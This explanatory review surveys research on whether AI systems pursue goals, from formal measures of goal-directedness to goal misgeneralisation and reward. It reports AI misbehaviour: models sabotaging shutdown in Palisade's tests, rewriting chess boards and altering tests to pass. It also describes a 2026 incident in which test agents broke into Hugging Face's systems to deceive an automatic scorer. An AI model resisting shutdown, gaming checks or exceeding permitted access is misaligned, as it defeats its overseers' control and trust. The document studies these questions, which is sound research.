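This is a mathematical version of Dennett's contrast between the intentional stance and prediction from physics. A falling stone is better described as a device, because a desire to reach the ground doesn't explain why its path is a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, since both descriptions are about equally simple. The Go-playing program AlphaGo includes a network that can choose strong moves without looking ahead. A mechanical description of this network would be an enormous list of weights, but "it wants to win at Go" is short. A system that only reacts to its inputs can therefore count as an agent.

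Orseau and colleagues test the idea on a triangle that moves around a grid containing four coloured balloons. If the triangle is a device, a table determines its next move from its last move and the kind of square in front of it. The table assigns one of four moves to each of the 24 combinations of last move and square, so there are about 280 trillion possible tables. If the triangle is an agent, it takes a shortest route to one of the balloons but makes mistakes at an unknown rate. Both descriptions allow for some randomness.

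Suppose the triangle is moving up through empty squares towards the red balloon, and it moves up ten more times. We can calculate the probability that it is an agent as follows:

- For an agent that wants the red balloon, each of these was the best move. Averaged over every error rate from 0 to 1, the chance of ten best moves in a row is 1/11. Red is one of four equally likely goals, so the agent family gives this behaviour a probability of about 1/44, or 0.023. (The other balloons add almost nothing.)
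- For a device, only one entry in the table matters, which is what to do after moving up with an empty square ahead. Averaged over all the probabilities that this entry could assign to the four moves, the chance of moving up ten times is 1/286, or 0.0035.
- The probability that the triangle is an agent is 0.023 / (0.023 + 0.0035), or about 87%.

This seems too high, because a habit of going straight on would explain the moves just as well. The device family does badly because it spreads its probability over many rules that don't go straight on, while the agent family includes only four goals. If a hundred balloons were scattered around the grid, the same ten moves would give a probability of only about 20%. Orseau and colleagues accept that the answer depends on which devices and goals an observer decides to consider.

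If the possible devices include every program, some of them will contain a planner and a goal and behave exactly like agents. Describing such a device takes only the extra bits needed for the planner, so the evidence for an agent can't exceed this fixed amount, however long we watch. Orseau and colleagues suggest penalising programs that take a long time to run, which counts against devices that plan. This can make everything look like an agent, because their scheme doesn't penalise agents for planning. They would compensate by penalising complicated utility functions more heavily.

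The method also allows an agent's goal to change. A triangle that heads for the red balloon and then turns towards the blue one can still count as an agent, as long as it doesn't switch goals too often.

### Would the system adapt?

The Bayesian comparison uses only what the system actually did. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. A thermostat doesn't meet this condition. If an electrician replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat will still switch the cooler on when the temperature falls to 66 degrees, and the room will get colder. A person who wanted a warm room would soon stop switching the cooler on.

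A mouse is a better candidate for an agent. Suppose it can smell whether some cheese is to its left or right, and moves towards it. An experimenter then installs a moving floor that carries the mouse right when it sets off left, and left when it sets off right. If the mouse learns to set off away from the cheese, its policy depends on what its movements achieve, and it counts as an agent. Kenton and colleagues turn this idea into an algorithm for finding agents from data.

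The result depends on what we allow the system to learn. If parcels start to break at the dock and the engineers retrain the robot, even a robot with only a lamp habit may change its behaviour, because the training algorithm has responded to the broken parcels. But if the engineers don't retrain it and it can't see that the parcels are breaking, even a robot whose goal is to deliver them intact will carry on as before. A good experiment would let the robot discover the change without altering its weights.

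*Measuring Goal-Directedness* raises a more technical objection. The algorithm needs someone to label certain variables as mechanisms, meaning settings that govern how other variables behave, but Kenton and colleagues don't define what makes a variable a mechanism. The algorithm classifies the same mouse as an agent only if the diagram includes these variables, although the diagrams with and without them describe essentially the same situation. It also gives only a yes or no answer.

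### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* proposes a score called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. It measures how much better we can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a certain goal than by guessing at random. The calculation has four steps:

1. Choose a candidate utility function U.
2. For each level of success at U, find the most random policy that achieves it. This policy assumes nothing about the system except how well it does.
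3. Choose the level whose policy best predicts the system's actual choices.
4. Subtract the accuracy of a uniform guess from the accuracy of that prediction.

For a single choice, the policies in the second step give each action a probability proportional to exp(β × U(action)). The number β represents how rational the system is. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and as β increases it picks the best option more and more reliably. If π is the system's policy, π_β is the predicted one and each decision has n options, the score is:

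MEG_U(π) = max over β of E_π [ Σ over decisions ( log π_β(choice) − log(1/n) ) ]

E_π means the average over what the system does. For example, a system might repeatedly choose between two options and pick the better one 90% of the time. If the better option has utility 1 and the other has utility −1, then β = 1.1 gives a policy that also picks the better option 90% of the time. The average log probability of this policy's predictions is 0.9 × ln 0.9 + 0.1 × ln 0.1 = −0.33. A uniform guess has an average of ln 0.5 = −0.69. The difference is 0.37 nats, where a nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms.

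| How often the system picks the better option | Score per choice (nats) |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 80% | 0.19 |
| 90% | 0.37 |
| 100% | 0.69 |
| 10% | 0.37 |

We can read the score as evidence against random behaviour. Over ten choices, the system in the example scores about 3.7 nats, so the goal-based model typically gives its choices about 40 times the probability that coin-tossing would. Longer tasks and larger sets of options allow higher scores, so we can't directly compare scores from different tasks.

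In the last row of the table, a system that picks the worse option 90% of the time gets the same score as one that picks the better option 90% of the time, because it is just as predictable. Its β is negative, and it is an example of the anti-rational planner discussed earlier. MacDermott and colleagues mention that we could give such systems a negative score, but this would be another assumption about what counts as pursuing a goal.

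The score depends on the candidate utility function. If a mouse goes right every time, and the cheese is on the left half of the time, its score is 0 relative to getting cheese but 0.69, the maximum, relative to being on the right. We can also search a class of utility functions for the one with the highest score, but then the result depends on the class. If utility can depend on the system's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, for the same reason that Shah's twitching robot was a perfect maximiser. MacDermott and colleagues therefore think it would not be very informative to measure a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it produces.

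Their experiments use a small grid in which an agent tries to reach a goal square without falling off a cliff, while wind sometimes blows it towards the edge. One policy was optimal except that it made 10% of its moves at random. It scored 2.4 relative to the grid's own reward, but 26.1 relative to the best utility function found by a neural-network search. When 90% of the moves were random, both scores fell below 0.1.

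In another experiment, MacDermott and colleagues made the goal easier to reach by widening it from one square to four. The optimal policy's score relative to the true reward fell from 37.8 to 18.9. This makes sense, because success is weaker evidence of a goal when more policies succeed. But the best score the search found stayed between 32 and 36. The optimal policy always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a goal of reaching those squares alone explained its behaviour better than a goal of reaching any of the four.

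This narrower goal is wrong, because the researchers derived the policy from the wider one. Blocking the nearest squares would expose the mistake if the agent then planned a route to the others. MEG can't detect the mistake from the original runs, because it measures how well a goal predicts behaviour under the observed conditions. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that future work add interventions like those of Kenton and colleagues. They also note that two almost identical policies can get very different scores if different first moves lead them to different parts of the environment.

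### Measures as proxies

Turning an intuitive idea like goal-directedness into a formula requires many choices. The forum post *Behavioral Sufficient Statistics for Goal-Directedness* proposes several measures, including how simple a goal is, how often and how efficiently the system reaches it, and how well it explains the system's actions. The last is based on how far each action falls short of the best one, as a fraction of the best one's value. If the best action is worth 10 and the system picks one worth 9, the shortfall is 10%. Adding 90 to every value doesn't change any preference, but it reduces the shortfall to 1%.

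A commenter argued from this flaw that, more generally, if several formulas seem equally reasonable but give different answers, we don't yet understand the concept well enough to measure it, and each formula is only a proxy. Goodhart's law will then apply as soon as someone optimises for a high score. The post's author eventually agreed.

MEG doesn't have this flaw, because rescaling the utility function or adding a constant doesn't change the score. But somebody still has to choose the variables and the class of utility functions. If developers rewarded low scores, they might get systems that pursue goals nobody thought to include.

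### Do language models use the abilities they have?

A system may do badly at a task because it lacks the ability or because it doesn't try. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two by comparing a model's performance with what it could have achieved by making full use of its abilities:

GD = (actual performance − random performance) / (performance with full use of its abilities − random performance)

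Suppose that towers built at random average 15 cm, and that a model could average 17 cm if it measured the blocks as carefully as it can. If its towers average 16.5 cm, it scores (16.5 − 15) / (17 − 15) = 0.75. A weaker model that could average at most 16 cm scores 1 if it reaches that average, even though its towers are shorter.

The researchers gave the models four tasks with three, four or five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm tall:

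| Task | What the model has to do | Abilities tested separately |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | Measure the blocks and build the tallest possible tower from two of them | Estimating heights |
| Cognitive effort | Divide blocks of known height into two towers that are as equal as possible | Listing, evaluating and selecting arrangements |
| Plan and execute | Choose such an arrangement and build it despite disturbances | The same, plus building a specified arrangement |
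| Combined | Measure the blocks, then plan and build the two towers | All of these |

Each measurement had a random error of about 10%, but the models could take any number of measurements. In the plan-and-execute task, there was a 20% chance that a random action would replace the model's chosen action, and a 20% chance that the report on the state of the blocks would include an irrelevant Wikipedia excerpt.

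Everitt and colleagues estimated each model's best possible performance by simulation. For information gathering, they took the true heights of the blocks and added errors the model had made when estimating heights. They then picked the two blocks that seemed tallest and recorded the tower's true height. They ran 10,000 simulations for each task and setting.

The experiments covered eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, with 30 runs for each task and number of blocks. No model clearly used its full abilities on the information-gathering and combined tasks, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model took fewer measurements per block when estimating heights was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run of the combined task, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of the five blocks once and wrote that it should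 probably take more measurements, but it did not, and it got a worse result than it could have.

The score differs from ordinary performance because it compares how well a model does with what its abilities allow. No model did the plan-and-execute task perfectly, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored very high because they did about as well as their separately measured abilities allowed. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o scored lower because they were almost perfect at building a specified arrangement on its own, but no better than the others at the full task.

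The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. Apart from the Gemini models, this order also matched how persistently they rebuilt a 15-block tower after it fell. Everitt and colleagues take this as a sign that goal-directedness is a fairly stable property of a model. This is encouraging, but all the tasks involve stacking blocks, and the researchers would like to see hundreds of tasks in dozens of domains.

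The gap was not mainly due to models getting worse as a conversation becomes longer. When the researchers led the Gemini models through the subtasks one at a time within a single conversation, the models generally did better than when they had to organise the whole task themselves. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its performance slightly, and telling it that its answer didn't matter lowered it, but the encouragement didn't come close to closing the gap.

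A low score doesn't show that a model has no goals. Developers may have trained it to keep its answers short or finish quickly, and such a goal would compete with careful measurement. People also weigh a task against saving energy. The score covers only the goal in the prompt, so researchers can't use it to find a goal that nobody has thought of. If a model also holds back on the small tasks, the researchers will underestimate what it can do, and the score may be too high. They couldn't include models that reason at length before answering, because those models often made up the environment's responses. Developers have since released much more capable agents, so we can learn little about current systems from these scores.

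Arghal and colleagues (2026) instead changed the environment while keeping the task equally difficult. They asked GPT-OSS-20B to find its way across grids of various sizes, then reflected, rotated or transposed the grids, or swapped the start and the goal. None of these changes made a statistically significant difference to its performance. This is good evidence against a memorised sequence of moves, which would fail on a rotated grid. But the model also responded to an object that was irrelevant to its goal. When two paths were equally short and one contained a useless key, it picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. It reached the goal in 71.4% of runs with the key present, compared with 75.5% on matching grids without it.

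### Is goal-directedness in the eye of the beholder?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. On their view, a score measures how well a system fits the model someone has chosen to describe it, not a property of the system itself.

Some of MacDermott and colleagues' examples concern goals that are out of reach. If a mouse wanders around a grid that contains no cheese, every movement is equally useless for getting cheese, so we can't tell whether the mouse is searching or walking aimlessly. MEG gives it a score of 0. This seems right if we treat the score as a measure of evidence, as they recommend, because the mouse's behaviour provides no evidence either way unless the grid contains cheese.

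It is harder to decide how precisely to describe a goal. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that particular piece, any cheese, any food or just an end to its hunger. It may want to eat the cheese now or keep it for later. Each description leads to a different utility function, and we can always add another detail. Rajcic and Søgaard consider an AI system with the goal of blocking administrator access to its own weights, and people could disagree just as much about what exactly counts as having that goal.

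They also point out that the usual models contain only one agent. Suppose two mice compete for the cheese, and one moves away from it. That mouse may have a poor sense of smell, or it may be bluffing. To decide which, we need to know what each mouse expects the other to do, including what it thinks the other expects of it. Methods from game theory can handle small cases, but the amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

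Rajcic and Søgaard are open to the reply that these measures are useful heuristics even if goals are elusive in theory, provided that researchers state their assumptions clearly and use the measures only where appropriate.

A stronger reply is that a measurement can be relative without being subjective. Speed is relative to a frame of reference, but two people who agree on the frame will measure the same speed. Likewise, anyone who uses the same utility function, variables and environment will get the same MEG score for a given policy. Experiments can also settle many questions about how to describe a goal. To find out whether the mouse wants cheese or just food, we can offer it grain. If two descriptions make the same predictions in every situation anyone could arrange, we can use either to predict the mouse, although the choice may still matter for working out what would be good for it.

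This reply defends only scores that come with a named goal. Other researchers can check the claim that a model scores 0.75 for building tall towers in a particular environment, but not the claim that it is "75% goal-directed". The reply is also less convincing when several agents interact. We can treat the second mouse as part of the first one's environment, but the first one's score may then change when the second mouse changes strategy.

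Rajcic and Søgaard would prefer to run AI systems in realistic simulations and study how goal-directed behaviour arises there, without defining the goals first. This would avoid some difficult definitions, but researchers would still have to decide which behaviour to look for. Rajcic and Søgaard also acknowledge that how people use AI agents keeps changing, so a simulation that is realistic today may not stay realistic.

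## When a trained system misbehaves, is it pursuing a goal?

Because reward depends only on what a system does, a system can perform very well in training and still end up with a goal that nobody intended, or with no goal at all. Whether it has a goal matters when it misbehaves. Developers can correct a habit or reword an instruction that the system misread, but if the misbehaviour serves a goal, the system may find another way to the same result if they block the first.

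### The coin at the end of the level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this gap between reward and goal with CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Only reaching the coin earned a reward. During training, the coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. The researchers trained their agents on 100,000 different levels for 200 million time steps, then moved the coin to random places within the character's reach. The agents still dodged the enemies and obstacles, but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

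This is goal misgeneralisation, in which a system in new conditions competently pursues an unintended goal that fitted the training data as well as the intended one. It differs from the usual failure of a proxy under Goodhart's law because the reward matched the intended goal exactly. The agents were rewarded only for collecting coins, and they scored badly on that reward.

More levels of the same kind would not have helped, but the agents became much better at going for the coin when the researchers placed it at random in just 2% of the training levels. Rohin Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment for *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that agents trained with coins spread over only the rightmost 20% of each level could find coins anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that another agent came to pursue the coin after it continued learning in the changed levels, without receiving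 any information about rewards there.

Even the agents that had only seen coins on the right may have been weakly attracted to them. Langosco and colleagues estimated how often an agent that couldn't see the coin would miss it, allowing for accidental collisions. Their agents missed it slightly less often. But there may be a more mundane explanation. *CoinRun* suggests that its own standard agent had a small advantage because it had learned to avoid monsters, lava and getting stuck.

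### Is "go right" a goal?

Because the coin was always beside a wall, the agents might have been heading for the wall. To test this, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. An agent reached it 114 times and ran straight through every time, so it seems to have learned to move in a particular direction rather than to reach a particular place.

The training method gave each agent two parts, an "actor" that chooses moves and a "critic" that predicts how much reward will follow. The critic's predictions were highest just before the wall, and a comparison of 950 images found no significant difference in them when a coin was present. So the two parts had learned different substitutes for the coin. Anyone who treated the critic's predictions as the agent's utility function would have expected the agent to stop at the wall.

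"Go right" could still be either a goal or a habit. The agents coped with levels they had never seen, so they were not repeating a memorised sequence of moves. But a short list of reflexes, such as "run right, jump at gaps, avoid enemies", might produce the same behaviour. The network had no memory and chose each move from the current picture. A useful test would be a level where the agent must first go left to reach the right-hand end. An agent relying on these reflexes would get stuck against an obstacle, while one with the goal of reaching the right might turn round.

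The researchers' maze experiment comes closer to this test. They trained an agent to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner, then moved the cheese. The agent ignored it and went to the corner. Reaching a corner of a maze often requires moving away from it at first, so "reach the upper right corner" is a better candidate for a goal than "go right".

In another maze, the agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line. When the researchers offered it a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89% of the time, although nothing in its training had favoured colour over shape. In a third game, which had twice as many chests as keys, an agent earned rewards for opening chests with keys. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agent collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to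 reach the keys shown in its on-screen inventory. This behaviour looks more like a response to seeing keys than a plan to use them.

Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralisation using a measure from Orseau and colleagues, the probability that a system is an agent and not a device. The system must earn little reward in the new conditions while its behaviour still fits models of agents better than models of devices. In a test on a grid, this probability was 99.99% for paths that led efficiently to the goal's old position, and about 7% for paths that mostly wandered at random. However, the researchers generated these paths with rules they had written, and did not calculate the probability for the trained CoinRun agents. They say the calculation quickly becomes intractable in complex environments. They also say their experiments don't show that the agents had learned to search internally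 for ways to achieve an objective.

### Does a trained system want reward?

An agent that reliably pursued reward would not run past coins if it could tell that the reward came from them. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argues more generally that we shouldn't expect trained systems to pursue reward. He calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably chooses reward over completing its task when it can't have both. A reward optimizer whose task is to eat pizza, for example, would give up the pizza to get the reward.

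Turner's argument concerns policy-gradient methods, which include the one that Langosco and colleagues used. In their simplest form, these methods change the network's weights after each action as follows:

change in weights = α × reward × gradient of log π(action | situation)

Here π is the policy, α sets the size of the step, and moving the weights along the gradient makes the action more probable. Suppose a network has a single weight θ and moves right with probability 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). At θ = 0 this probability is 50%, and the gradient for moving right is 0.5. If the network moves right, earns a reward of 10, and α is 0.1, then θ rises by 0.1 × 10 × 0.5 = 0.5. The network will now move right about 62% of the time.

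The training calculation is the same whether the network moved right to reach the coin, to be on the right, or to obtain reward. Reward is a multiplier in the training algorithm and need not appear in the network's inputs. Turner describes reward as chiselling patterns of thought into a network. Training can strengthen a pattern that aims at reward itself only if that pattern already influences behaviour.

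*When is reward ever the optimization target?* reports an objection by the writer Gwern, who thinks reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms. Gwern's view is most plausible for systems that plan. Suppose a program learns to predict the reward each plan will bring, then carries out the plan with the highest prediction. If it learns that pressing a button brings reward without any work, it will press the button. Turner added a note in 2023 restricting his essay to methods without such a model of the world, so the two positions partly concern different systems.

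Language models complicate the question because they can learn about reward from text. They also often exploit flaws in their tasks, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in METR's tests. Turner says in a later reply on his website, TurnTrout, that such cases almost always involve unintended solutions, such as writing the expected answers into a program so that it passes its tests. He distinguishes this from seeking reward for its own sake. The distinction is useful, but it doesn't establish what goal the models have. A model that writes in the answers might have the goal of passing the tests, pleasing its user or maximising its reward, and in ordinary training all of these lead to the same action.

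### Several motives, one training record

Redwood Research's *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025), by Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris, begins with three predictions about what will motivate powerful AI systems. Some people predict that these systems will pursue reward, others that they will have a collection of context-dependent habits of thought, and others that they will have almost any long-term goal. Mallen and Shlegeris point out that all three predictions have the same justification, which is that a system with any of these motivations could do very well in training. Their general principle is that we should expect AI systems to have patterns of thought that lead to behaviour which causes those patterns to be selected.

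Suppose developers train a model to write programs and score its work with automatic tests. At least four motivations could earn the same scores:

| Motivation | Why it does well in training | What it might do once nobody scores its work |
|---|---|---|
| To get high scores | Good programs score well | Lose interest, or look for something else that counts as a score |
| To write working programs | Working programs score well | Carry on writing them |
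| To achieve some distant aim | High scores get the model released, which helps the aim | Pursue the aim directly when it can |
| None, only a bundle of habits | Each habit has led to reward before | Depends on which cues are still present |

Training can't select between motivations that always lead to the same behaviour. Suppose two patterns start with influence in the ratio 9 to 1, and each round of training multiplies a pattern's influence by an amount that depends on the reward it earns. If both always earn the same reward, the ratio stays at 9 to 1. But if the weaker pattern gains 1% more per round, it will be ahead by about 16 to 1 after 500 rounds. This compounding may be why a few misplaced coins had such a large effect in CoinRun. If training never includes cases where the motivations lead to different behaviour, the outcome depends on which patterns the network was likely to acquire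 in the first place, and researchers know little about that.

A follow-up post, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, says that nearly identical behaviour in training can lead to radically different outcomes in use. It also concedes that the model omits an important influence, a system's reflection on its own motivations, which may change them. A commenter on *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* asked how the model applies to systems that keep learning after release, since selection would then never stop. These gaps are serious if we use the model to predict an AI system's motivations, but they matter less if we use it only as a list of explanations to rule out before attributing a goal to a system.

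### The shutdown tests

In 2025, the research group Palisade gave language models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 frequently sabotaged the shutdown mechanism, sometimes even when Palisade had warned it that a shutdown might come and told it to comply. Many people took this as a sign of self-preservation.

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, by Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, describes a rerun of a very similar set-up with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Complying with the shutdown prevented the model from submitting its answers, so it had two conflicting instructions. The researchers varied the instructions and ran 1,000 episodes of each version:

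| Version | Episodes in which Gemini complied |
|---|---|
| No advance warning | 7% |
| Warning that a shutdown may come and that the model must allow it | 84% |
| Clear statement that allowing the shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same statement, and the model learns that a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| Original instructions, but the shutdown comes after the model has submitted its answers | 100% |

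OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 episodes of each of the last three versions. If a model never resists in 1,000 episodes, we can be 95% confident that it would resist less than about 0.3% of the time under the same conditions.

The 7% in the first row overstates how often Gemini resisted shutdown. Rajamanoharan and Nanda counted any response other than an immediate request for the next problem as noncompliance, so their figure includes episodes where the model saved its work or submitted its answers early. Palisade had counted only successful sabotage. The clearer instructions also changed two things at once. They gave the shutdown priority, and they told the model to keep requesting problems, because it had sometimes stopped issuing commands as a way of accepting the shutdown.

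The model's written reasoning pointed to the same explanation. Whenever Gemini failed to comply despite the warning, it wrote that it had to finish its task or save its progress. In 89% of these episodes, it also wrote that the shutdown message might be part of the real challenge. Another copy of Gemini classified the reasoning, and the researchers checked a sample. They compare the situation to an escape room in which a voice announces that picking up a key will end the game. A player might well assume that the real puzzle is to get the key without ending the game.

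Palisade had also tried its own clearer instructions and found that some resistance remained. When Rajamanoharan and Nanda used Palisade's wording in their set-up, it reduced resistance less than their own wording did. They concluded that the models were so sensitive to wording that the tests provided little evidence for or against self-preservation. A member of the Palisade team later reported agreeing with Nanda that the resistance came largely from something like a drive to complete the task, not from a general wish to survive.

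A critic commenting on the post argued that this explanation missed the point. People worry about self-preservation because it is useful for almost any goal, so a model trying to finish some maths problems has a reason to avoid being switched off. If clear instructions override that reason, the critic said, this shows only that the model currently gives more weight to instructions. One of the post's authors replied that he worries much less about a goal the user has set for one session than about a goal the model carries from one situation to another, if developers can make the first kind harmless by adding a sentence. The critic answered that a new goal in every session could still lead to the same dangerous behaviour each time.

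Both are probably right about different questions. The experiments count against a strong survival drive, which should have made the model resist shutdown even after the researchers clarified the instructions, or when the shutdown came after the task. They don't rule out a weak one, as Rajamanoharan and Nanda acknowledge. In every version with full compliance, the model had clear instructions to shut down, which could mask a mild preference for continuing. A version in which the task is finished and the model may choose whether to shut down could reveal such a preference. Another commenter suggested creating the conflicting goal through further training instead of instructions, which the researchers expected would strengthen resistance.

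*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) accepts that some leading systems may resist shutdown in some situations, but suggests that most of Palisade's results for twelve other models could be evidence against widespread resistance. It also questions whether such tests support the much stronger claim that future systems will resist shutdown when the result would be an existential catastrophe.

### Lessons from a chimp

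The confusion over the shutdown tests has a precedent. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares research on AI "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. Washoe, a chimpanzee, learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan. Researchers raised the animals almost as their own children and recorded the most impressive examples, without working out how often such combinations would occur by chance.

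The psychologist Herb Terrace was at first enthusiastic about teaching apes sign language, and raised a chimpanzee called Nim. When he analysed videos of every interaction between Nim and the trainers, he found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the right signs, and that Nim might simply have learned that making many signs brought food or tickles sooner. Nim's 16-sign "sentence" about an orange was little more than repetitions of "give", "me" and "eat".

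Summerfield and colleagues find similar problems in research on scheming: too much reliance on anecdotes, too few control conditions, unclear theories, and language that attributes beliefs and desires without good reason. For example, people often report that GPT-4 deceived a worker on the website TaskRabbit by claiming to be blind, but they seldom mention that a researcher suggested using TaskRabbit and operated the website for the model.

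Several experiments lack a comparison that could rule out a simpler explanation:

| Finding | Simpler explanation | A comparison that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Models perform badly on purpose when told to | They follow instructions | Give them a reason to perform badly but no instruction |
| Models "hack" a game of chess | Some of the "hacks" are just unexpected, perhaps bad, moves | Count only attempts to alter the board |
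| Models waver between shutting down and finishing a task | Their instructions conflict | Use an equally strong but harmless conflict |
| A model blackmails an employee in a fictional company | The story leaves few other ways to reach its goal | Offer acceptable alternatives |

The chess finding partly holds under the stricter count, since o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games and DeepSeek R1 did so in 8%. For the shutdown tests, Summerfield and colleagues suggest asking a model to recommend one dessert while telling it that another is better. If the model wavers as much over desserts as over being shut down, we don't need a survival drive to explain its behaviour, but any extra wavering over shutdown would still need an explanation.

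Summerfield and colleagues also compare a language model to an actor playing a gangster. We can learn little from the performance about the actor's own desires, or about what the actor will do after the play. This is a good reason not to infer a lasting goal from one fictional scenario, but it is only limited reassurance about systems that can act in the real world. A model playing a gangster could still cause harm if it had access to a company's email. The researchers want better experiments because they take seriously the possibility that AI systems scheme.

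### What did OpenAI's agents want?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nobody had designed these tests to see whether models would scheme. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating, and reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had communicated through a shared message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% were copies of an internal research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

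The investigators concluded that the agents' main goal was a passing score. By one estimate, 30 to 40% of the target programs were impossible to exploit in the permitted way, and agents assigned these programs looked for ways to deceive the automatic scorer. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. For roughly 30% of agents, the main motive was instead to find solutions or records of other agents' attempts, though the investigators often found it hard to separate the two. Many agents had only a vague hope of finding something useful.

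A second motive was helping other agents. Some agents shared discoveries that they could no longer benefit from themselves, and some risked failing their own tasks to gain information for the group. An agent that cared only about its own score would have had little reason to do either.

Unclear instructions explain less here than in the shutdown tests. The agents were told which method they had to use and that they would fail if they used another. They often wrote that they were acting outside the task, and a few held back on ethical grounds, but most continued. Their behaviour also changed depending on how useful it seemed. One leading agent expressed hope that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to its task. When other agents found no sign of a connection, it seemed to lose interest in the attack.

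Other evidence is also consistent with a trained response to the presence of other agents. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the main phase of the attack quickly joined in, and they may have treated requests from other agents as instructions. One researcher noted that training had taught the agents to collaborate in certain cases, but the investigation did not examine whether this explained their behaviour. We would expect the same rate of participation whether the agents had learned a habit of joining any group of agents or wanted to help the group.

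The evidence consisted of about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files. This was far too much to read in six days, so Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation. It made mistakes that they did not notice for some time, and it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. Wijk calls the model's analysis "very credulous" in The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. The investigators did not catch it lying but weren't confident that they would have noticed if it had. According to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026), Greenblatt had no strong reason to suspect sabotage this time but expects that to change.

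The investigators say they are less confident about this incident than about simpler ones that people can examine by hand. Their account of what the agents were working on seems fairly secure, because the messages, assignments and actions all support it. Their account of why each agent took part seems less secure, because it relies more on written reasoning, which may not reveal what caused an action. They found only rare and weak signs that agents reasoned about hiding from people, but could not rule out stronger cases.

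### Three comparisons

Suppose a coding model can't repair a program and alters the program's tests in 40% of runs, so that they pass. It may be trying to get a pass, or it may have a habit of editing whatever file produces an error. The developers can compare its usual behaviour with what it does after each of three changes:

| Change | Habit of editing files that produce errors | Goal of getting a pass |
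|---|---|---|
| Say clearly that the model may report failure but must not alter the tests | May continue, unless the wording interrupts the habit | Stops if the model puts the instruction first |
| Say that nobody will use the test results, and leave the files as they were | Continues | Stops |
| Make the test files impossible to edit | Tries to edit them, then stops | Looks for another way to pass |

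Changing the instruction is the easiest comparison but often the least informative. If the model stops misbehaving, the developers have a way to control it in that setting, but either explanation could still be right. If it continues after a clear prohibition, they can rule out a simple misunderstanding.

Removing the benefit is equivalent to making the lever-pressing rat's food less valuable. The tests are the cue and have to stay in place, because deleting them would stop the behaviour whether it came from a habit or a goal. The developers also need some evidence that the model believes what they told it. Gemini often suspected that the shutdown message was part of a puzzle, and a coding model might likewise assume that the test results still count.

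Developers can test whether the model adapts by blocking its usual route to a pass. If it finds a quite different route, a habit of editing files can't explain that. If it gives up, they can check whether it merely lacks the ability by asking it directly to find another route in a harmless copy of the task.

Several goals can still fit the model's behaviour after the three comparisons. A model that stops when nobody will use the results, and finds another way to pass when the old one is blocked, might be pursuing either a pass on the tests or the user's approval. The developers could distinguish between these goals by telling the model that the user will be unhappy with a pass obtained by altering the tests, but that the automatic scorer will still accept it.

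Investigators need access to the model to make such comparisons after a real incident. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants future inquiries to examine whether agents would have behaved even worse in other circumstances, and whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour. A full inquiry could take weeks or months. In the Hugging Face case, Wijk and colleagues could not run the main model, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either.

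## Do the choices of language models reveal a utility function?

Language models are much easier to question than robots. A researcher can put thousands of choices to a model, start a new conversation for each one so that no answer affects the next, and repeat any question in different words. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) used such questions to fit utility functions to the choices of 23 models, and concluded that "value systems have already emerged in AIs". Other researchers have since criticised this way of measuring preferences and tested whether fitted utilities predict what models do outside the questionnaire.

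### Fitting utilities to 500 outcomes

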